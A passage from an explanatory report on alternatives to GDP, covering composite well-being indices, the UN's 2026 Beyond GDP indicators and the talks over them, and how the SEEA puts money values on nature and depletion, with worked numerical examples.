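| Patterns in the data | Statistical techniques such as principal components analysis | They reproduce correlations, and the value judgements stay hidden |
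| Equal weights | Every component counts the same, as in the Human Development Index | The choice is arbitrary |
| Experts or the public | Panels and consultations | Results depend on who takes part and how the organisers put the question |
| Individual preferences | Surveys, observed choices or data on life satisfaction | Preferences are hard to measure |

Principal components analysis finds the combination of indicators that explains most of the variation between countries. If three of four indicators closely follow income and the fourth, loneliness, is unrelated to them, loneliness will get almost no weight, however much people suffer from it. Equal weights are easier to explain, but the weight each area of life gets also depends on which indicators the designer includes. With one indicator each for health, schooling and income, health counts for a third. If the designer adds a second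 health indicator, health counts for half.

Preference-based weights have the best claim to reflect what people care about. One way to estimate them is to use surveys in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. If a 10 per cent rise in income goes with an extra 0.05 points, and an extra year of healthy life with 0.1 points, then the year is worth roughly a 20 per cent rise in income. This assumes that income and health cause the differences in satisfaction, and that a 7 means the same thing in every country and decade. Fleurbaey cites work by Claudia Senik and Alberto Prati that casts doubt on the second assumption. Americans' ratings of their current lives have barely changed over time, but when they look back they consistently say their lives have improved. Life satisfaction measured by those remembered improvements has risen much as GDP has.

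People would still disagree about justice even if data on their preferences were perfect. Fleurbaey identifies four main schools of thought: egalitarian, libertarian, meritocratic and utilitarian. He proposes that each have its own index and dashboard. A simple libertarian index could divide each person's income after tax by their income before tax, so a rich person who pays 40 per cent in tax would count as worse off than a poor person who pays no tax.

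Having four rival indices would reflect the disagreement, but it would also make it harder for countries to unite behind a replacement for GDP, as in the earlier model of lock-in. Politicians could also cite whichever index made them look best. Schrager made the same complaint about the UN's 31 indicators.

### Money as the common unit

Another way to combine unlike things is to price them. The ecological economist Herman Daly and the theologian John Cobb did this in their 1989 Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare. They kept it close enough to gross national product to appeal to mainstream economists, and regarded it as a temporary measure. The Genuine Progress Indicator, which followed in 1995, differs from it in only a few components.

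Both indices start from consumption and add benefits that GDP omits, mainly unpaid work. They then subtract the costs of inequality and environmental damage, along with "defensive" spending, which is money people spend only to protect themselves from harm or repair it. An example with invented figures, in billions, shows how such an index can fall while consumption rises.

| Component | Year 1 | Year 2 |
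|---|---|---|
| Household and government consumption | 800 | 820 |
| Unpaid work | 250 | 250 |
| Defensive spending | −50 | −51 |
| Loss from inequality | −100 | −102 |
| Environmental damage | −120 | −150 |
| Index | 780 | 767 |

Consumption grows by 2.5 per cent and the index falls by 1.7 per cent. But if the statistician had halved the price of each unit of environmental damage, the index would have risen from 840 to 842. Prices act as weights in the index, and prices for nature are especially hard to establish.

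The designer also has to decide whose costs to count and over what period. In *Modelling the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare (ISEW)*, Dallinger, Van Eynde and colleagues (2026) calculate two versions of the index for Spain. The narrow one covers benefits and costs that people in the country experience during the year, such as local air pollution. The broad one also includes changes in the stock of capital and harm that falls later or abroad, such as climate damage and the depletion of fossil fuels. Researchers have also revised other components over the years, and critics complain that results from different studies are no longer comparable.

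Dallinger and colleagues put both versions into a computer model of the Spanish economy and tested three policies: a carbon tax, income redistribution and shorter working hours. The index grew in every scenario, and it grew most with all three policies combined. But it ended lower with shorter hours alone than with no policy change, which surprised the researchers. A likely reason is that the index counts consumption and unpaid work but not leisure, so someone who works less and rests more appears only to have lost income.

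They conclude that the index captures social and environmental effects better than GDP does but underestimates environmental costs. Because it measures everything in euros, enough extra consumption can always offset a damaged ecosystem in the total. They would prefer separate limits for the environment and minimum standards for social conditions, which requires several numbers.

### The UN's 31 indicators

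In the Pact for the Future, a September 2024 agreement, UN member states asked for "a limited number of country-owned and universally applicable indicators" to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed a group of 14 experts in May 2025, co-chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. That October, the need for 15 to 20 indicators was emphasised at an event in Geneva on the group's work, according to the United Nations (2026). The final report, published in May 2026, has 31 indicators.

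| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Disposable income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, overlapping deprivations |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, trust, environmental assets |

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP took nearly half of its indicators from the Sustainable Development Goals, so that many countries could start with data they already have. It kept environmental limits separate from wealth to avoid what it calls a "sustainability mirage", in which growth in other kinds of capital hides the loss of nature. Dallinger and colleagues make the same objection to an index expressed in euros.

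The data come out much more slowly than quarterly GDP, with an average lag of two to four years for several indicators. With a four-year lag, a government could serve a full term before the figures reflected its first budget. Some series have very few data points. Nearly 80 per cent of countries have data on violence against women by their partners, but only for 2018, so nobody can use them to track progress. The group wants every indicator updated at least once a year.

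Several indicators are also distant proxies. The group measures human capital, meaning the skills and health people will bring to the future, by the share of young people neither working nor studying and the years of life lost to early death. It acknowledges that its measures of capital need further work.

### Two unfinished headline numbers

The experts recommended that the UN develop a small number of headline indicators to publish alongside GDP, but they could not agree on any. They included two options as illustrations. The first is household disposable income per head, adjusted for inequality. Statisticians would raise the figure for countries that are more equal than the world median in a fixed base year and lower it for countries that are less equal.

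The group leaves the choice of inequality measure open. One candidate is the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has everything. A simple formula that fits the description, based on a measure Sen proposed in the 1970s, is:

adjusted income = income per head × (1 − Gini) ÷ (1 − reference Gini)

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 30,000 | 32,000 |
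| Gini | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Income × (1 − Gini) | 21,000 | 17,600 |
| Adjusted income, if the reference Gini is 0.35 | 32,308 | 27,077 |

Country B is richer on average, but A is well ahead after the adjustment. The third row shows the average income of the poorer of two residents picked at random, which is 21,000 in A and 17,600 in B. Dividing by the reference ensures that a country with typical inequality keeps its ordinary income figure, and does not affect the ranking.

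The formula penalizes inequality fairly heavily, but A would stay ahead of B even with a weaker penalty. Multiplying each Gini, including the reference, by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the penalty, and A stays ahead as long as that number is above 0.37. At 0, the formula compares only average incomes, and B is ahead.

The second option starts with the first and deducts a penalty for each area, such as health or environmental quality, in which a country falls short of a benchmark. The size of each penalty would depend on how much income people would give up for an improvement in that area. Benoît Decerf, Fleurbaey, Carol Graham and Lustig set out such an index in a 2026 paper. Lustig was co-chair and Graham was chief editor for the UN report, and Decerf and Fleurbaey advised the group.

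Suppose life expectancy in A is six years below the benchmark, while B meets it. If people would give up 3 per cent of their income for each extra year, A's figure falls to 32,308 × 0.97⁶, or about 26,900, and B ranks above A again. If they would give up only 2 per cent, A's figure is about 28,600 and A stays ahead. The ranking depends on one percentage point in an estimate of people's preferences. The group thinks the existing research on health is good enough to supply such weights, but nobody has yet derived them for some other areas.

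Two months before the report, *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the UN Economist Network, proposed a competing headline figure called gross national sustainable development. It would combine an improved version of GDP with an index of the median household's living standards (World Economic Forum, 2026). The UN system alone had therefore produced three candidates for one headline number, in addition to the 232 alternatives that researchers had already counted.

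### The negotiations

UN member states began discussing the report on the day of its launch, 7 May 2026, at a meeting chaired by Spain and Guyana. Most delegations praised it, though they had received it only about two days earlier. The United Nations transcript of the meeting shows why a headline number will be difficult to negotiate. Pakistan pointed out that the experts had not settled how to combine the indicators, and that countries would need to know the weights if the results were to affect their access to development finance. Russia feared that subjective indicators could lower a country's headline score and cost it funding. It also insisted that GDP should remain the principal macroeconomic indicator.

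Supporters of reform also disagreed about using the new measures to decide who gets cheap loans. The Philippines, speaking for a group of middle-income countries, wanted the measures to inform these decisions. New Zealand, speaking also for Canada and Australia, replied that this should not be their main purpose, because other indices already serve it. If a headline number did help to allocate loans, governments would have reason to judge its weights by how the results affected them. In the example above, whichever of A and B stood to gain from a low score would have a motive to dispute the value assigned to a year of life.

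New Zealand also advised against renegotiating the 31 indicators in the General Assembly. It proposed leaving them to the UN Statistical Commission, the body of national chief statisticians, and finishing the political talks before a summit on the Sustainable Development Goals in 2027.

In July, Spain invited written comments for an "elements paper", a summary of positions to prepare for negotiations. The guiding questions covered headline indicators, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN talks. IISD also reported that George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme acknowledged that some people had hoped the experts would propose a single index, and suggested that one could evolve later. Commentators outside the negotiations were more impatient. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed published reactions to the report and found that the most common recommendation was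 to develop one or more headline indicators, although some writers warned that a single figure would defeat the purpose of moving beyond GDP.

Spain received more than 160 submissions, and member states got the elements paper on 4 September. By then, a preference was emerging for a limited set of internationally comparable indicators that each country could add to. According to the United Nations, some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few and others wanted a single composite index.

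The talks resumed on 10 November 2026, with Malaysia replacing Guyana alongside Spain. Their roadmap starts with discussions of individual themes and leads to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Countries can use the dashboard without waiting for the resolution, and by July Mexico had mapped 21 of the 31 indicators.

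## Putting a money value on nature

GDP combines bread and haircuts by multiplying each quantity by its price. Anything statisticians want to add to GDP or subtract from it needs a price too, because they can't subtract 300 hectares of lost wetland from a total in euros. A dashboard can report the hectares directly, but an adjusted headline figure needs a money value for them, and most of what nature provides has no market price.

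The System of Environmental-Economic Accounting (SEEA), a United Nations companion to the SNA, sets the rules for this work. One volume covers individual resources such as oil and timber. Another treats a whole ecosystem as an asset, so it counts the cleaner air, stored carbon and places to walk that a forest provides, as well as its timber. When the UN Statistical Commission adopted the ecosystem volume in 2021, it left the chapters on money values outside the standard.

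### Exchange value and welfare value

National accountants use exchange value, which is what something sells for, or would sell for, in a market. Environmental economists usually want welfare value, which is the most people would be willing to pay for it. The difference between the two is consumer surplus. In an example from the United Nations' *Monetary Valuation of Ecosystem Services and Assets for Ecosystem Accounting* (2022), a shopper pays €3 for milk but would have paid €4. The exchange value is €3, the welfare value is €4 and the surplus is €1.

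Accountants leave out the surplus because the shop's sale and the shopper's purchase are one transaction, which the accounts must record at the same value on both sides. The shop received €3, and the extra euro is nobody's revenue. Leaving out the surplus also keeps the total consistent. GDP omits it for milk, medicine and everything else, so adding parks at welfare value to milk at exchange value would exaggerate the importance of parks.

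Economists want to count consumer surplus because it is part of what people lose when something disappears. Tap water is cheap, but a household would pay far more than its water bill to avoid going without. The OECD's *Measuring Natural Resources in the National Accounts*, a guide to the 2025 rules, points out that national accountants describe what happened, while economists doing cost-benefit analysis compare what would happen under different policies. The guide cites work by Fenichel and colleagues (2024) showing that changes in real wealth at exchange values can, under certain conditions, match changes in welfare. That helps with tracking a country's welfare over time, but not with deciding whether to keep a particular park.

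### A park with no entrance fee

Suppose the demand for visits to a public park is P = 10 − Q/100, where P is the entrance fee and Q is the number of visits a year. Entry is free, so people make 1,000 visits a year. The park has three possible values.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exchange value | Fee of 0 × 1,000 visits | 0 |
| Simulated exchange value | Fee of 5 × 500 visits | 2,500 |
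| Welfare value | ½ × 10 × 1,000 visits | 5,000 |

The simulated figure is the most that an owner could collect by charging a single fee. A fee of 4 would attract 600 visits and raise 2,400, and a fee of 6 would attract 400 visits and raise the same amount. The welfare value is the area under the demand curve. The keenest visitor would pay almost 10 and the least keen almost nothing, so the average is 5 and the total over 1,000 visits is 5,000.

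For a service without a market, the SEEA allows statisticians to estimate the price that would apply if a market existed. It therefore accepts the 2,500 rather than zero, although simulated markets belong to the last group in its order of preference. It excludes the 5,000 from the main accounts, but statisticians can show that figure in a separate table that links exchange values to welfare values. They can also record the 2,500 as 1,000 visits at 2.50 each, because people made 1,000 visits, not 500.

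The simulated value depends on which kind of market the statistician imagines. If the park costs 1,000 a year to maintain however many people come, the United Nations method deducts that cost and leaves 1,500. If each visit also adds 2 to the costs, the statistician can instead set the fee where supply meets demand, at 2, which gives 800 visits and a value of 1,600.

The simulated value can also be less than half the welfare value. Suppose a second park also has 1,000 free visits with a total welfare value of 5,000, but a few of its visitors would pay a great deal and most would pay very little. If its demand is Q = 1,000 × e^(−P/5), the fee that raises the most revenue is again 5, but only about 368 visits remain and the simulated value is 1,839. The first park would therefore have a much higher value in the accounts, although both are worth the same to their visitors.

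The choice of measure can change a decision. Suppose a city could replace the first park with housing that has a welfare value of 3,000 a year after costs. The housing looks better than the park if the park is valued at its exchange value of 2,500, but much worse if the park is valued at its welfare value of 5,000. The second comparison is the right one because it uses welfare value for both projects.

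Statisticians can count what visitors spend on fuel, fares and travelling time instead of imagining a fee. Researchers often value the time at a third of the hourly wage. This spending is real, but it depends on how hard a park is to reach as well as how much people like it, so a park that everyone walks to could be valued at almost nothing. The United Nations report recommends using both methods and taking the lower figure.

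### Where the prices come from

The SEEA prefers prices that are close to real transactions and ranks the methods accordingly.

| Preference | Source of the price | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A price for the service itself | A landowner's charge for cutting standing timber |
| 2 | A market for something similar | The local price of the same wild mushrooms |
| 3 | A price contained in another transaction | The extra that buyers pay for a home near a park |
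| 4 | Spending on related goods | Visitors' travel costs |
| 5 | Expected spending or a simulated market | The cost of a sea wall that could replace mangroves |

GDP already includes the value of some of nature's services, but attributes it to other producers. When wild bees pollinate an orchard, the whole sale of apples counts as the farmer's output. To value nature's contribution, statisticians have to divide up this existing value. If a farm sells rice for 100 and spends 40 on fuel and fertiliser, 30 on labour and 18 on the use of its machinery, the remaining 12 is the contribution of the land and its ecosystem. Economists call this remainder the resource rent. Recording it separately does not raise total value added, because statisticians enter the 12 both as an output of the ecosystem and as an input to the farm. Including cleaner air would raise the total, because households breathe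 it without buying anything.

Replacement cost is a common method for valuing services like flood protection. If a sea wall costing 2 million a year would protect a coast as well as its mangroves do, the mangroves' protection is worth up to 2 million a year. The method is valid only if the wall would do the same job, no cheaper substitute exists and people would want the wall if the mangroves disappeared. Without that last condition, a statistician could give a high value to the protection of an empty coast that nobody would spend money to defend.

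Another way is to estimate the damage that the mangroves prevent. Suppose that a severe storm has a one in ten chance of striking each year and would cause damage of 200 without mangroves and 80 with them. The mangroves then prevent 120 of damage per storm, or 12 a year on average. Under the United Nations report, statisticians should use the lower result when both methods are available. The damage-based value rises if developers build hotels behind the mangroves, because the mangroves then prevent more damage, even if the trees haven't changed.

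Estimates of health benefits can easily include consumer surplus by mistake. A forest that filters polluted air may reduce hospital bills and save lives. The hospital bills are exchange values and can go into the accounts. Most estimates of the value of saving a life are based on what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, which includes consumer surplus, so they cannot go into SEEA accounts without adjustment. Excluding consumer surplus is consistent in an account of the economy, but it would be a poor basis for a decision about air pollution.

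### A species that nobody visits

People may care whether a rare frog survives in a remote swamp they will never see. Economists call this existence value, or bequest value if people want the frog to survive for the sake of later generations. The United Nations' *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2024) excludes both of these non-use values from the main money accounts because nobody interacts with the swamp, so there is no transaction to record.

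The SEEA has a separate heading, "ecosystem and species appreciation", under which a country can record physical data such as the number of frogs. Researchers can also estimate non-use values in money, usually by asking people what they would pay, and present the results beside the accounts. By contrast, the rules count the possibility of using an ecosystem in the future, or "option value", as a kind of use, which can enter the value of the asset through the services people expect the ecosystem to provide.

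According to the UN Statistical Commission's *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2021), respondents to the consultation on the draft mostly supported leaving out non-use values, although its summary acknowledges that these can be large. *Environmental accounting*, a post on the environmental economics blog Pannell Discussions, calls it "crazy that a debate is needed". People value Ningaloo Reef in Australia when they snorkel there, the post notes, but also when they are at home and know it is in good condition. For threatened species, it argues, non-use values make up most of the benefit. Accountants cannot record a purchase that nobody made, but a government that used only the resulting total would have no reason to protect a threatened species that people value but do not use.

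### What a lasting resource is worth today

An oilfield or a forest can produce income for many years. Few ecosystems and mineral deposits come up for sale, so statisticians usually estimate the value of such an asset from the income they expect it to yield. They give less weight to later income, using the net present value formula:

V = R₁ ÷ (1 + r) + R₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + R_T ÷ (1 + r)^T

R is the resource rent in each year, T is the number of years the resource will last, and r is the discount rate. A deposit that yields a rent of 10 a year for 20 years yields 200 in total. Its present value is about 164 at a discount rate of 2 per cent and about 98 at 8 per cent. The last payment of 10 adds 6.7 to the present value at the lower rate and 2.1 at the higher one.

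The discount rate matters even more for resources that last longer, which puts living ecosystems at a disadvantage.

| Rent of 10 a year | At 2% | At 4% | At 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 20 years | 164 | 136 | 98 |
| For 100 years | 431 | 245 | 125 |

If a forest that lasts a century and a mine that lasts 20 years yield the same annual income, the forest is worth more than two and a half times as much as the mine at a discount rate of 2 per cent, but only about a quarter more at 8 per cent. National accountants look for a rate consistent with market values. Many environmental economists favour a lower, social rate for public assets, because at higher rates the interests of people who will be alive in 80 years hardly count.

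The World Bank uses a discount rate of 4 per cent over 100 years in *The Changing Wealth of Nations*, its database of national wealth. *Integrating Ecosystem Assets in the World Bank's Changing Wealth of Nations Program* (Onder and Van Rompaey, 2024) acknowledges that a uniform rate is "not ideal", because countries differ in growth, risk and preferences, and the results are sensitive to the rate chosen. The Bank also assumes that annual rents will stay at their 2020 level and, for forests, that the forested area will not change. Nobody expects these assumptions to hold everywhere, but the paper defends them as the least subjective of countless possible forecasts.

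### How depletion can turn growth into decline

Once a natural resource has a money value, statisticians can subtract the value of what a country uses up. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts subtracts this depletion from net domestic product, whereas the 2008 edition recorded it only as a change in a country's assets. The OECD guide explains that the new rule treats an oilfield like a machine, because production uses up both.

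The following example is in constant prices, so that a rise in the oil price does not count as more depletion.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 104 | +4.0% |
| Wear of produced capital | 15 | 15.5 | |
| NDP under the 2008 rules | 85 | 88.5 | +4.1% |
| Depletion | 8 | 13 | |
| NDP under the 2025 rules | 77 | 75.5 | −1.9% |

GDP rises by 4, but depletion rises by 5. The country has increased its output by pumping oil or felling timber faster, and its output after deductions is lower than the year before. NDP under the old rules would not have shown this fall, because it deducted wear on machines, which was normal, but not depletion.

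The result depends on the discount rate. A common way to price depletion is to divide the value of the whole stock by its quantity and multiply by the amount extracted. If the 20-year deposit above yields the same quantity each year, one year's extraction uses up a twentieth of it, worth 8.2 at a discount rate of 2 per cent and 4.9 at 8 per cent. If the statisticians had used 2 per cent in the table and all the country's resources were like that deposit, switching to 8 per cent would reduce depletion to 4.8 in the first year and 7.8 in the second. NDP would then rise from 80.2 to 80.7, although the amounts extracted would be the same as in the table. Any change that cut the price of the resources by more than 30 per cent would turn the decline in NDP into growth.

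A government could therefore improve its record by changing the rate, much as Argentina could affect what it owed under the securities by choosing when to adopt a new base year. An international rate would stop countries from choosing their own, though it would not necessarily be correct.

NDP also leaves out much of nature. The new deduction covers only resources that somebody can own and that have an economic value, such as minerals, fish stocks and forest land. It excludes most of the atmosphere and the high seas, as well as ecosystems as such. Draining an unpriced wetland or emitting carbon dioxide therefore does not reduce a country's NDP. But if the country lets an overfished stock recover, the recovery counts as negative depletion and raises NDP.

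### Five valuations of American minerals

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis tried to value the country's minerals in 1994, before Congress halted the work. Minerals were relatively easy to start with, because companies sell them and data on reserves exist. The Bureau used five methods, which the National Research Council's *Accounting for Subsoil Mineral Resources* later reviewed. The resulting estimates of the reserves' value in 1991 ranged from $471 billion to $916 billion, or 3 to 7 per cent of the value of the country's buildings, equipment and inventories.

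The lowest and highest totals came from two closely related methods, which differ only in how they deduct the value of the mines, wells and equipment already counted in the accounts. Both multiply the current profit on each barrel or tonne by the entire reserve. This avoids choosing a discount rate, but it assumes that profit per unit will grow at the discount rate, so that a barrel sold in 20 years is worth as much today as a barrel sold now. The National Research Council found strong evidence against that assumption and concluded that both methods tend to overvalue reserves.

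Such estimates can also change sharply when prices change slightly. In one of the review's examples, a country has 100 million ounces of gold that sells for $350 an ounce and costs $335 an ounce to extract. At a profit of $15 an ounce, the reserve is worth $1.5 billion before deducting capital. If the price of gold fell by 3 per cent, to $339.50, the profit would fall to $4.50 an ounce and the reserve would lose 70 per cent of its value.

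The Bureau's present value method reduced the higher of the two estimates by 11 to 14 per cent with a discount rate of 3 per cent, and by 30 to 37 per cent with a rate of 10 per cent. Both discount rates are net of the expected growth in profits. For oil and gas, the Bureau also tried a formula based on how production from a field declines and another based on the prices companies had paid for reserves. Sales provide limited evidence because they are rare and because a buyer of an oilfield usually acquires equipment, debts and obligations to pay royalties along with the oil.

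Discoveries caused a different problem because the Bureau treated newly found reserves as investment. This would have raised GDP for 1987 by between $17 billion and $65 billion, or 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. In most years the effect on growth would have been small. But in 1970 the Bureau's figures added the Alaskan oil finds, worth almost $100 billion in 1987 prices, and total investment would have jumped by 26 per cent. The revised GDP series showed no recession in 1970 and a false one in 1971, which would have misled a central bank that relied on it.

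The 2025 SNA avoids this by keeping mineral discoveries out of production while still deducting depletion. That makes growth steadier, but a country that finds as much oil as it pumps will still record depletion every year. From 1958 to 1991, additions to mineral reserves in the United States about equalled what the country used up. The Bureau's method would have left the level of NDP for 1987 almost unchanged, whereas the 2025 rules would have lowered it.

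### From a few studied forests to the whole world

Ecosystem accounts have to rely on much less evidence. More than 34 countries were compiling them experimentally by March 2021, according to the United Nations, but researchers have studied only a small share of the world's forests and wetlands. To fill the gaps, statisticians use value transfer, which applies values from places that have been studied to places that have not.

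The simplest version copies a value per hectare from one site to another. Suppose a forest beside a city receives 50 visits per hectare each year, worth 4 each, so its recreation value is 200 per hectare. A remote forest with the same trees receives one visit per hectare, so its value is 4, and copying the figure of 200 would overstate it by a factor of 50. A better version estimates an equation for how the value varies with population, income and distance, then applies it to each forest using that forest's own data.

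For its 2024 wealth accounts, the World Bank used this second approach to value recreation, wild foods and other non-wood products, and the protection of water supplies. Onder and Van Rompaey describe how researchers collected existing studies, mapped them and linked each one to data on the surrounding people, climate and ecology. The researchers then used statistical models and machine learning to predict values for the world's forests in squares of about 10 by 10 kilometres. The resulting map looks equally detailed everywhere, even in regions with hardly any studies.

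The Bank valued mangroves by running computer models of storms and flooding with and without the trees. It left the carbon stored in ecosystems out of its main wealth total. The whole world benefits from that storage, so it is unclear which country should get the credit, and the prices of other assets may already include some of the benefit. Gaps in the data can matter as much as the method. Fish farming is missing from the accounts, and a rough calculation from a pilot study suggests that the natural capital it uses may be worth four times as much as marine fish stocks.

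### Whether a rough price is better than none

The easiest objection to document is false precision. One agency, using much the same data, produced mineral totals that differed by a factor of almost two, even though companies trade minerals every day. Estimates for clean air or recreation can hardly be more reliable. Defenders of such estimates reply that leaving depletion out of a national total amounts to pricing it at zero, which is certainly wrong for oil. That is a good argument for subtracting something, but while people who use GDP can learn that it omits depletion, they can't tell how uncertain an adjustment is without a published range.

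Uncertainty about prices affects measures of change less than it affects totals. The World Bank tracks real wealth by weighting the physical change in each asset by its share of total value. Suppose that machines and buildings make up 90 per cent of a country's wealth and grow by 2 per cent, while forests make up 10 per cent and shrink by 5 per cent. Wealth grows by 1.3 per cent. If the true price of the forests is twice as high, wealth still grows, by about 0.7 per cent. Price errors mattered more in the earlier NDP example because depletion was growing quickly. Statisticians can show how much these assumptions matter by publishing results for several prices and discount rates.

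Most ecosystem services have no observable prices, so the United Nations advises countries not to attempt volume measures like those in the national accounts, and suggests adjusting the money totals for general inflation instead. A rise in the adjusted total may therefore come from a healthier forest or from a higher price for what the forest provides. For this reason, the valuation report recommends publishing the physical data alongside the money values.

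Critics also object that putting a price on nature treats it as if it were for sale. The accounts already put a money value on state schools and the army, mostly by adding up their costs, without implying that they are for sale. But a simulated fee for a free park does assume that somebody could fence it off and charge. When researchers ask people to imagine such a fee, some refuse to answer or say zero in protest, and the United Nations report warns that how researchers treat these answers can substantially change the estimated demand.

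Dallinger and colleagues' objection to an index in euros also applies to these totals. The SEEA acknowledges that its figures are not a comprehensive measure of the value of nature, but readers can easily miss that warning once the figures are reduced to a single number in a headline.

The UN Statistical Commission reports that specialists raised notable concerns about value transfer during the consultation on the SEEA and helped the drafters revise that section. Defenders of value transfer point out that the alternative is to leave most of the world's ecosystems out of the accounts or wait decades for local studies. That justifies using transferred values for a rough global picture, but not for deciding whether to build a road through a particular wood, where a local study would cost little compared with the road.

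Pannell Discussions makes a broader complaint, which would apply even if every price were accurate. To choose a policy, a government needs to know what would happen with and without it, how likely it is to fail and what it would cost. An account of a country's ecosystems contains none of this. The post argues that the accounts can at best warn that something is going badly wrong, and that physical data would probably be enough for that. The United Nations report largely agrees about policy choices, saying that accounts can complement cost-benefit analysis but not replace it. The complaint is therefore strongest against governments that have promised better decisions from the accounts alone. It is weaker against NDP, which needs prices only for the resources a country uses up. Most of those, such as oil, timber and fish, already have a market.

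## Making the new accounts an official standard

If two countries price their forests by different methods, nobody can compare the results. A rival to GDP therefore needs common rules as well as good methods. The SEEA's first handbook appeared in 1993 and its first official standard in 2012. By then, its statisticians had largely given up correcting the headline total and were building separate accounts to accompany it.

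### From a corrected total to separate accounts

The earliest environmental accounts described resources in physical units. In 1978 Norway's environment ministry, worried about hydropower, overfishing and the new oil and gas fields, commissioned some from the national statistical office. *How Natural Capital Accounting/SEEA Experimental Ecosystem Accounting Supports Policy Making* (Edens, 2020) dates the push to adjust GDP and NDP to the second half of the 1980s. In 1989 the World Resources Institute, an American research group, showed that deducting the loss of Indonesia's natural resources would significantly cut the country's growth rate. The World Bank and the UN then tested a method in countries including Mexico and Papua New Guinea, and the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio called on all governments to set up environmental accounts.

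Bartelmus's *SEEA Revision* recounts that the 1993 handbook offered an environmentally adjusted net domestic product (NDP). This measure subtracted from GDP the wear of machines and buildings, the depletion of resources and the degradation of the environment, for instance by pollution. One way to price degradation is to estimate what polluters would have had to spend to avoid it. But if firms had spent that money, their prices and output would have changed, and so would the GDP from which statisticians subtract the cost.

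A group of about 30 statisticians first met in London in 1994 to work on such problems, and the London Group has met regularly ever since. *30th Anniversary of the London Group Meeting* (Vardon, 2024) collects members' memories. Glenn-Marie Lange recalls very strong disagreements in Tokyo in 1996 about valuation and whether to adjust GDP at all. Walter Radermacher remembers that the most heated arguments at the 1997 and 1998 meetings were often about money values. At the 1998 meeting, in a French abbey, a few members sketched a framework on a napkin. One of them, Rob Smith, thinks that meeting did a great deal to shape the field.

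The 2003 edition still gave no single recommendation on several disputed points. In 2007 the UN Statistical Commission decided to turn the SEEA into an international standard, and in 2012 it adopted the Central Framework. This volume covers flows of energy, water and materials, stocks of resources such as timber and minerals, and environmental taxes and spending. It explains how to deduct depletion from income, but not how to deduct the cost of pollution. A separate volume covers ecosystems, but in 2013 the Commission recognised it only as a basis for further testing.

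Peter Bartelmus, an economist who had co-written the 1993 handbook, regarded this as a retreat. In *Environmental–Economic Accounting*, Bartelmus (2014) called the new framework "curtailed". It concentrated on environmental spending and economic resources, which the conventional national accounts already covered, and left degradation to the experimental volume. *Environmental–Economic Accounting* proposed a comprehensive satellite system instead of a limited standard. Countries would not all have had to agree on a satellite system, so it could have kept the adjusted total.

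The best answer to Bartelmus is that statisticians could agree on physical accounts and produce them. Counting hectares of forest raises hard questions of definition, but it doesn't require deciding what a hectare is worth. Physical accounts are also useful without prices. Edens, a UN statistician, reports that many of the accounts governments use in policy are in physical units, and describes the change of aim as a gradual move from adjusting NDP towards measuring wealth.

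This answer is only partly convincing, because the accounts that are easiest to produce may not be the ones people need. Edens cites a 2019 review by the European Court of Auditors, which found that the EU had chosen its compulsory accounts largely according to what data existed and how much work they would cause. Mexico's statistical office publishes an NDP adjusted for both depletion and degradation, so one country can produce such a figure if it accepts the assumptions behind it, but getting all the others to accept the same assumptions was harder.

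### Who decides, and why a revision takes years

The Statistical Commission has 34 member countries, which the UN's Economic and Social Council elects for four-year terms, according to the UN (2026). It meets for only about four days a year, so expert committees do the drafting. The UN Committee of Experts on Environmental-Economic Accounting (UNCEEA), which the Commission set up in 2005, is responsible for the SEEA.

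The Central Framework is going through its first update. UNCEEA's *Report of the Committee of Experts on Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2024) and *Update of the SEEA Central Framework* give the timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The Commission supports considering a revision |
| Early 2024 | The Commission approves the update |
| July to September 2024 | 115 organisations comment on a list of issues |
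| March 2025 | The Commission endorses a final list of 29 issues |
| 2025 | Four teams write short notes defining the questions, then start drafting answers |
| 2026 | Three rounds of consultation on the proposed answers |
| 2027 | Consultation on the draft chapters |
| 2028 | The Commission decides whether to adopt the text |

The work takes so long partly because the experts have to settle many small but difficult questions. In November 2025 about 20 of them spent a week in New York on draft notes covering 12 issues, according to *Meeting of the SEEA Central Framework Technical Committee* (2025) from the UN Statistics Division (UNSD), which supports the committees. One question was whether water behind a dam is a produced asset, like grain in a silo, or a natural one, like water in a lake. They could not agree, so they decided to put the options out for consultation without recommending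 one. They supported accounts of stored carbon in tonnes but generally saw valuing it in money as problematic.

Nine of the 12 issues went out for comment in February 2026. Two on consistency with the SNA followed in June, and UNSD moved the issue on carbon stocks to the third round, planned for October and November. If consultation doesn't resolve a dispute, it can go from the team that drafted the note to a technical committee, then to UNCEEA's bureau and finally to the full UNCEEA.

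The SEEA also has to fit other standards that are changing at the same time, including the SNA and the manual for government finance statistics. In New York, the experts preferred to keep the SEEA's own classes of plants and animals, so someone will have to write a key linking them to the SNA's classes.

Most of this depends on voluntary contributions and on staff time that statistical offices donate. In February 2026, UNCEEA's bureau heard that a lack of funds made an in-person annual meeting unlikely, according to UNCEEA's *Meeting of the Bureau of the UN Committee of Experts* (2026). The committee instead scheduled three online sessions in June, totaling seven and a half hours for all its work, as UNCEEA's *21st Meeting of the UN Committee of Experts on Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2026) shows.

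### The compromise of 2021

The ecosystem accounts went through a similar process. Five working groups and more than 100 experts produced 26 papers, according to the UN, and two global consultations followed in 2020. Assigning money values remained the main difficulty, for the reasons given in the previous section. In March 2021 the Commission dealt with this by giving parts of the same book different official status. UNCEEA's *Report of the Committee of Experts on Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2021) reproduces the decision.

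| Chapters | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | The accounting framework and the physical accounts | International statistical standard |
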